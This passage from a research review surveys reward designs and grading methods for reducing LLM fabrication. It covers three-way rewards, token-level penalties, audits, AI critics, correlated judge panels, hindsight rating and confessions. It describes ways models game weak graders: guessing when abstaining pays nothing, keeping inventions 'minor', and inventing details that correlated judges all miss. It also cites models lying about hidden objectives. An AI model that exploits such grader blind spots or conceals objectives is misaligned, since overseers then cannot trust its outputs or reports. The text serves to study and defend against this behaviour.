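|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Three-way | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 90% confidence target | 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| All-or-nothing (Chen and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

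In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the three-way reward with a two-way reward that gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on short factual questions from the CRAG benchmark. Before training, Llama with retrieved documents answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly. After training with the two-way reward, it answered 60.3% correctly and 39.5% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. With the three-way reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 24%.

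Without retrieved documents, the two-way reward raised Llama's average error rate on four benchmarks from 53.1% to 63.3%, whereas the three-way reward lowered it to 20.5% and reduced accuracy by only about one point. The two rewards differ only in the value of "I don't know", so this is clean evidence that a reward can teach a model to guess. No lenient rater was involved, though, because the checker marked the guesses as wrong. Wei and colleagues also included an RLHF baseline, whose average error rate stayed within five points of the untrained model's, sometimes above and sometimes below.

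Another experiment comes close to testing the formula. The researchers varied the reward for abstaining, which changes how confident a model must be for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 57.7% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 56.6% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 50.5% |

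Abstention rose with the bar, as the formula predicts. Raising the bar from 25% to 50% cut wrong answers by 7.5 points and correct answers by only 1.1. Raising it to 75% cut wrong answers by another 3.6 points and correct answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining is best. But their truthfulness score is correct answers minus wrong ones, with zero for abstaining, so it favors the reward that uses the same values.

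Chen and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward gives an admission of ignorance the same score as a correct answer, so answering never raises the expected reward. Only the KL penalty keeps the model from declining every question. On PopQA, a set of short questions about entities that range from famous to obscure, the 8B model came to abstain on 55.2% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told it to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

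All these bars assume that the grader catches every wrong answer. If the grader catches only a fraction *p* and accepts the rest as correct, the bar for a stated target of *t* drops to

$$q > 1-\frac{1-t}{p}.$$

A 90% target sets the same confidence threshold as the biography example, in which a detail added 0.10 and a detected error subtracted 1, because the ratio of gain to loss is the same. If the grader catches only a fifth of the errors, the threshold therefore falls to 50%.

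The answer to a short question makes one claim, but a biography makes many, and Kalai and colleagues note that it would be natural to count degrees of error there. Scoring each claim separately would do that. With a 90% confidence target, a true claim earns one point and a false one loses nine, so a biography with 19 true claims and a false one about a prize earns 10 points, compared with 19 if the model leaves the prize out. Adding true claims doesn't shrink the deduction, whereas under a proportional reward it does. But each added claim still earns a point, so the model can offset the false claim with nine trivial true ones.

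### Penalties for sentences and tokens

When GRPO uses a single score for the whole answer, it raises or lowers the probability of every token together. If a biography with 19 true claims fails because of one invented prize, training makes the true claims less likely too. Several methods therefore penalize the part that is wrong.

Li and Ng score each sentence *z* of a model's reasoning against supplied evidence:

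$$R(z)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if the evidence supports it}\\ 0 & \text{if the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it}\\ -1 & \text{if the evidence contradicts it.}\end{cases}$$

One reward design scores each statement in a model's reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 if the evidence does neither. It adds the average of these scores to a reward for a correct final answer. In a biography of 20 one-claim sentences where only a prize is invented, the average would be 0.90 if the evidence contradicts the prize and 0.95 if it doesn't mention it. The design includes a zero score because reasoning contains many harmless phrases such as "Wait", but inventions that the evidence can't settle also score zero.

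Li and Ng then adjust the training signal for each sentence. They reinforce supported sentences and discourage contradicted ones, whether or not the whole answer scored above average. Sentences that scored zero keep the signal of the whole answer. This step therefore adds no penalty for an invented prize that the evidence doesn't mention. If the prize appears in an above-average answer, training reinforces it as strongly as a true claim.

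Li and Ng's method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at recognizing false answers on the HaluEval benchmark from 48.0% to 83.0%. Later comparisons with other models found smaller gains. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with the method, and it scored 54.3% on HaluEval, compared with 51.1% when trained with ordinary GRPO. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it scored about one point lower than with GRPO.

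Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, give a score of −1 to every sentence that the checker doesn't find faithful to the source. They apply these scores only when the final answer is correct. When the checker finds such a sentence, they also cut the reasoning off there and have the model continue again from the text before it.

On five question-answering tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the source supported 79.8% of the answers produced with the method, and accuracy was 62.3%. The same two figures were 69.5% and 54.2% for Li and Ng's method, and 77.3% and 38.7% for ordinary GRPO. Because the method combines stricter scoring with the new continuations, the gain can't be credited to the scoring alone.

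Hu and colleagues use no outside evidence. They have the model check each step of its reasoning against its other attempts at the same problem, and score agreement +1 and contradiction −1. If the model wrote several biographies of the same person, an invented prize that changed between them would lose reward, but the same invented prize in every biography would not. They chose this signal after analyzing faulty reasoning from two 4-billion-parameter models. In nearly 70% of the faulty cases, the model gave the right answer when they asked about the disputed fact separately.

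BALTO, the method that Li and colleagues propose, goes down to single tokens. A checker extracts the factual claims, compares each with the source document and marks only the words that make a claim false. If an answer has *N*⁻ wrong tokens and *N*⁺ tokens in true claims, the training signal for a token is

$$A=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the token is wrong}\\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a true claim}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

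Suppose the invented prize takes up two tokens and the true claims take up 95. The two false tokens each get −1 and the others about +0.02, so the signals sum to zero. Training shifts probability from the false detail to the true ones and does not favor a shorter answer. A second invented detail gets the same −1 per token as the first, and an error-free answer gets no signal. Length still affects training because the method divides each answer's total by its number of factual tokens, so doubling the true claims would roughly halve the training pressure against the prize.

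BALTO produced the largest share of error-free answers on all three tasks with both models. With Qwen3-8B, the shares were 97.5%, 98.4% and 92.5%. On FinLLM-Eval, giving true tokens a fixed credit of +1 raised informativeness from 57.9% to 77.4% but cut the error-free share from 92.5% to 49.6%. Giving them no credit lowered informativeness to 36.1% and the error-free share to 78.2%. Penalizing the whole false claim instead of only the wrong words also lowered both.

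Li and colleagues also measured the effect of mistakes by the checker. The error-free share fell from 92.5% to 87.5% when the checker randomly missed 20% of the wrong tokens, and to 76.5% when it wrongly flagged 20% of the tokens in true claims. Random misses therefore did less harm than false alarms, as they did in the code experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*.

Compared with human annotation on 90 samples, the real checker extracted 88.8% of the claims and recognized 92.4% of the false ones. These figures imply a detection rate of roughly 80%, several times the rate for crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. But the checker is given the relevant document, and no such document may exist for the chemist.

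The gains also came with a real loss of content. For Qwen3-4B, the product of the error-free share and informativeness fell from 62.2% to 53.3% on RAGTruth and from 57.1% to 37.3% on FinLLM-Eval, although this measure favors the untrained model, whose informativeness is 100% by definition.

### When one serious error fails the answer

A grader who cares more about some errors than others can fail an answer for one serious error and deduct a little for each minor one. If an answer with *n* claims has *S* serious and *M* minor errors, a simple version is

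$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } S>0\\ 1-M/n & \text{if } S=0.\end{cases}$$

The 20-claim biography scores zero if the invented prize counts as serious and 0.95 if it counts as minor, so the label affects the score far more than the number of errors does. Like any all-or-nothing rule, this one adds no penalty for further errors once an answer has failed. It also rewards a model that can predict the labels for keeping its inventions minor, which could produce the small, hard-to-notice fabrications that a stricter rubric was supposed to prevent.

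Severity weights are a milder alternative. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) used them in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* to grade translations of the ancient physician Galen. From a maximum score of 100, they deducted 1 point for each minor error, 5 for each major one and 25 for each critical one, scaled per 100 words. One critical error in a 215-word passage therefore deducts 11.6 points and leaves 88.4, which they still count as a low pass. In a 100-word passage, the same error would leave 75. These weights share the weakness of the proportional reward, because adding text shrinks the penalty for an error. Failing the answer outright avoids this, but only for errors that the grader notices and considers serious. The grader may overlook a plausible but invented prize near the end of a biography, or consider it minor.

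## Making false claims easier to detect

Even a very large penalty doesn't deter false claims that nobody finds, and crowd workers caught only about a tenth of the faulty texts written in an assertive style. To raise the detection rate, a developer can check a few answers very thoroughly or try to make raters more likely to catch errors during ordinary rating.

### Auditing a few answers thoroughly

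Suppose a developer picks 5% of answers at random, has someone check every claim in them, and subtracts *L* from an answer's reward for an invented prize. The expected penalty for inventing a prize is then 0.05*L*. If mentioning a prize adds 0.10 to the reward, including one that is surely false lowers the expected reward once *L* exceeds 2, which is 20 times what the prize adds. To make the model leave out every prize it is less than 90% sure of, *L* has to be 20.

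On average, a rare large penalty deters as well as a frequent small one, but it makes training much noisier. Every row of the table has the same expected penalty of 0.20, so the invention loses 0.10 on average in each. The last column shows how many answers with the invention are needed for this average loss to reach two standard errors, if nothing else about the answers varies.

| Share of answers audited | *L* | Standard deviation of the penalty | Answers needed |
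|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 16 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.40 | 64 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.87 | 304 |
| 1% | 20 | 1.99 | 1,584 |

GRPO, the algorithm used in most of the stricter reward designs, can cancel the effect of a large *L*. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues explain in *Think Twice* (2025) that it divides each answer's distance from the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose eight answers would score the same except that four include the invented prize. In 81% of such groups, nobody audits any of the four, and they score one standard deviation above the average. If an auditor catches one, it falls about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, however large *L* is, while the other three remain above the average. Averaged over all cases, training favors the prize at any *L*.

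Real answers also differ in other ways, which increases the standard deviation and shrinks the prize's advantage, so audits could still deter fabrication. But beyond some point a larger *L* adds no further deterrence, and the developer has to audit more answers or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

A large *L* also increases the penalty from the auditor's mistakes. If *L* is 20 and the auditor wrongly faults one true claim in ten, the average penalty for a true detail is 0.05 × 0.10 × 20 = 0.10, which cancels what the detail adds. The model then gains nothing by including details, even ones certain to be true, and "I don't know" becomes the safer reply to many questions.

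Thorough checking is slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), raters with search results checked about 15 sentences an hour. At that rate, a 20-sentence biography would take one rater about 80 minutes, and auditing 5% of 100,000 such biographies would take nearly 7,000 hours. None of the experiments described here trained a model with audits of this kind.

### Asking about accuracy alone

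An easier change is to ask raters a narrower question. In a second experiment, Wu and Aji had raters judge the same answers separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language. The table shows how many Elo points GPT-4 took off, relative to the correct 100-word answer, when it gave one overall verdict and when it judged accuracy or helpfulness alone.

| Change to the answer | Overall | Accuracy | Helpfulness |
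|---|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 67 | 80 | 6 |
| About three minor factual errors | 276 | 207 | 136 |
| Half the length, no errors | 386 | 42 | 375 |

When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it ranked the long answer with one error below the short correct one, reversing its overall verdict. By the same rough estimate as before, an answer now needs about 95 extra words to make up for one invention, up from nine or ten. The bend in GPT-4's penalty also disappeared, as the penalty was 80 points for the first error and about 64 for each later one. This may be chance, because the original bend was within the noise, but it would also be expected if the tolerance came from weighing errors against other virtues.

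Crowd workers improved little. They deducted 30 points for one error but only 20 for about three errors. Asking raters about accuracy doesn't help if they can't or won't check the facts.

A developer who needs a single reward can easily lose this benefit when combining the ratings. If she adds GPT-4's accuracy and helpfulness ratings with equal weight, one error lowers the total by 86 points and halving the length lowers it by 417, so ten extra words again offset a fabrication. Accuracy needs a much larger weight, or a veto. The method has the advantage that Wu and Aji tested it on single plausible errors, and it needs only three queries instead of one.

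Rewording the request can also help a model judge detect errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) describes two models reviewing research manuscripts with 145 known errors. Telling them to verify the content raised the share they detected from 12.1% to 22.2%, at almost no cost. In the illustrative biography, where the break-even detection rate was 14%, the same increase would make fabrication unprofitable. However, detection rates varied widely by kind of error. With the ordinary prompt, one of the models caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims, but neither caught any reversed trends.

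### Showing raters a critique

A developer can have another model point out possible errors to raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments also wrote more complete reviews, and OpenAI reports that a second trainer preferred these to unassisted reviews more than 60% of the time.

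A subtle bug in a working program is like a false prize in a good biography, except that a reviewer can run the program. The only evidence from outside code comes from ChatGPT training answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT claimed to find a problem in one of these answers, contractors who reviewed it again with the critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second contractor gave answers first rated flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of that difference must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted ratings because they considered it too expensive, so the effect on fabrication is unknown.

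Critics also invent errors. The versions of CriticGPT that caught more bugs also reported more imaginary ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between the two would be best for training. Later models have the same problem. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), five models asked to review a flawed claim always produced some criticism. One of the researchers checked 100 of the reviews by hand and found that 44 identified the actual flaw and 56 raised a different issue. A rater can't use a critic that always objects to tell the biography with the false prize from the one with the real prize.

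A rater's correct suspicion affects the reward only if it changes the rating. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disputed 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). The detection rate in *pL* should therefore count only errors that lead a rater to lower the score.

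The experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closest to the case of the invented prize, because raters judged single sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Unaided raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time. But people did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers tested nine ways of helping people with these hard cases.

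The only assistance that clearly helped raters was search results and quoted evidence without a verdict. Raters who saw these were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for unaided raters. When the fact-checker also showed its reasoning and verdict, raters did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Using the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of evidence-assisted raters for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy, the best result in the study.

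The benefit of assistance didn't last. After more practice, unaided raters reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set, and showing them evidence no longer helped with the hard cases. Showing them the full output, with verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. These figures also count true sentences that raters accepted, so they don't measure what share of false sentences the raters caught.

A critic can also advise a weaker model judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic cut the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making it reject many more right ones. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge mostly summarized the criticism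 without checking it. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the method needs only modest extra computation. But these answers were wrong as a whole, and the judge could test them against the problem it was given, which it can't do with a detail such as a chemist's prize.

### Judges that read an answer twice

A judge can also act as its own critic. Jiao and colleagues trained a reward model that compares two answers in two passes. In the first, it picks the few criteria that matter most for the prompt, such as factual accuracy, and notes possible problems. In the second, it rereads both answers with those problems in mind. The idea is that a judge can't examine any one criterion closely if it has to consider them all at once.

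The larger of their two models, with 14 billion parameters, scored 85.9% on RM-Bench, the benchmark that sets correctness against style, while the best conventional reward model in their comparison scored 70.9%. Replacing the targeted second pass with a general instruction to reconsider lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points, so some of the gain comes from targeting that pass. A third and fourth pass lowered accuracy, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that the model began to report errors that weren't there, as critics do.

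These results come from general benchmarks of paired answers, none of which isolates one invented detail in a good answer. Rereading can expose a contradiction or a claim the judge can identify as false, but it can't show that an obscure chemist never won a prize, because the model doesn't look anything up. The method is also slow, taking 9.5 to 15.9 seconds per comparison, while conventional reward models took 0.015 to 0.25 seconds. Comparing every pair among eight answers would require 28 judgments, which would take more than four minutes with the faster version unless the judgments ran in parallel.

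### Why more judges add so little

Adding more judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because judges trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. If each judge misses half of all fabrications, nine judges with independent errors would all miss the same one in only 1 of 512 cases.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers or model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as

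$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best member beat the panel. Asking the judges to reason first made their errors more alike. Some of the items are ambiguous, so some answers counted as errors may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

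Even strong judges from competing companies tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But a majority vote of the three frontier judges alone was slightly more accurate (93.3%) than a majority vote of the mixed panel of eleven (91.5%).

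Neither study tested invented details, but the problem should be at least as bad with them. If no judge's training text mentions the chemist and one judge accepts an invented prize as plausible, the others probably will too. A model trained against the panel can then learn to invent details that all the judges miss, while the developer pays for nine judgments per answer. Penalizing any claim that even one judge flags would catch more inventions, but if each of the nine judges independently flagged 10% of true claims by mistake, this rule would penalize about 61% of true claims.

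### Rating after the consequences are known

Raters can learn things from the consequences of an answer that they can't learn by rereading it. In the shopping experiment, the assistant trained on ratings given after the purchase served buyers better than the one trained on immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues explain that this should work even with simulated outcomes, because an assistant can raise an immediate rating by raising the customer's expectations, but it can't change an outcome that the simulator draws independently of the conversation.

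People made better purchases with the assistant trained on hindsight than with the one trained on immediate ratings. Liang and colleagues valued a purchase that failed the requirement at −1, no purchase at 0, and a suitable purchase at up to 1, depending on its price. The average was 0.43 with the hindsight-trained assistant and −0.16 with the other. Some of the benefit carried over to other tasks, with the hindsight-trained assistant scoring 0.50 on a set of hallucination tests, up from 0.44 before training.

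This tested single plausible inventions, but only ones that mattered to the buyer, who would discover at home that the television had no 8K screen. The method can miss other false claims. If the assistant wrongly says that a suitable television lacks an 8K screen, a customer who buys nothing will never discover the error. Most readers of a biography will also never do anything that reveals whether the chemist won her prize. The method also requires a simulated decision and outcome for each conversation, which is easy with a table of product features and much harder for open-ended questions.

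### Training models to report their own lapses

The model may be able to report that it made the prize up. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method for eliciting such reports, which it calls confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate account of where it fell short, and training rewards this account only for its honesty. Admitting a lapse doesn't lower the reward for the original answer, so the model gains no reward by hiding it.

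For the same reason, confessions don't deter fabrication directly. They raise *p* but keep *L* at zero, so an invented prize that adds 0.10 to the answer's reward still adds 0.10 after the model admits to it. If the developer deducts points for admitted inventions, the model gains by not admitting them. Confessions are therefore more useful for warning users or measuring how often a model fabricates than for penalizing fabrication in training. They also can't reveal a false claim that the model believes.

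A related method, self-report fine-tuning, trains a model on example conversations. According to Chaurasia, Tan and Li, who examined it in 2026, each conversation starts with a factual question, which the model answers falsely in half of the examples. The model is then asked whether it lied, and it either admits the lie or confirms that it told the truth.

Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that this honesty carried over to a quite different test, questioning models about hidden objectives. The answers revealed these objectives almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct). The untrained model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. But a hidden objective is much more to conceal than one false detail. A model can also consult an objective written in its instructions, whereas it may have no record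 of having guessed at a prize.

The training takes little compute, since it only requires fine-tuning on short conversations, but Chaurasia and colleagues report that it also leads the model to make more factual mistakes on questions similar to those in its training. This is perhaps unsurprising, because half of the example conversations begin with a false answer, and a model that learns from the whole conversation learns to imitate the lie as well as the admission.
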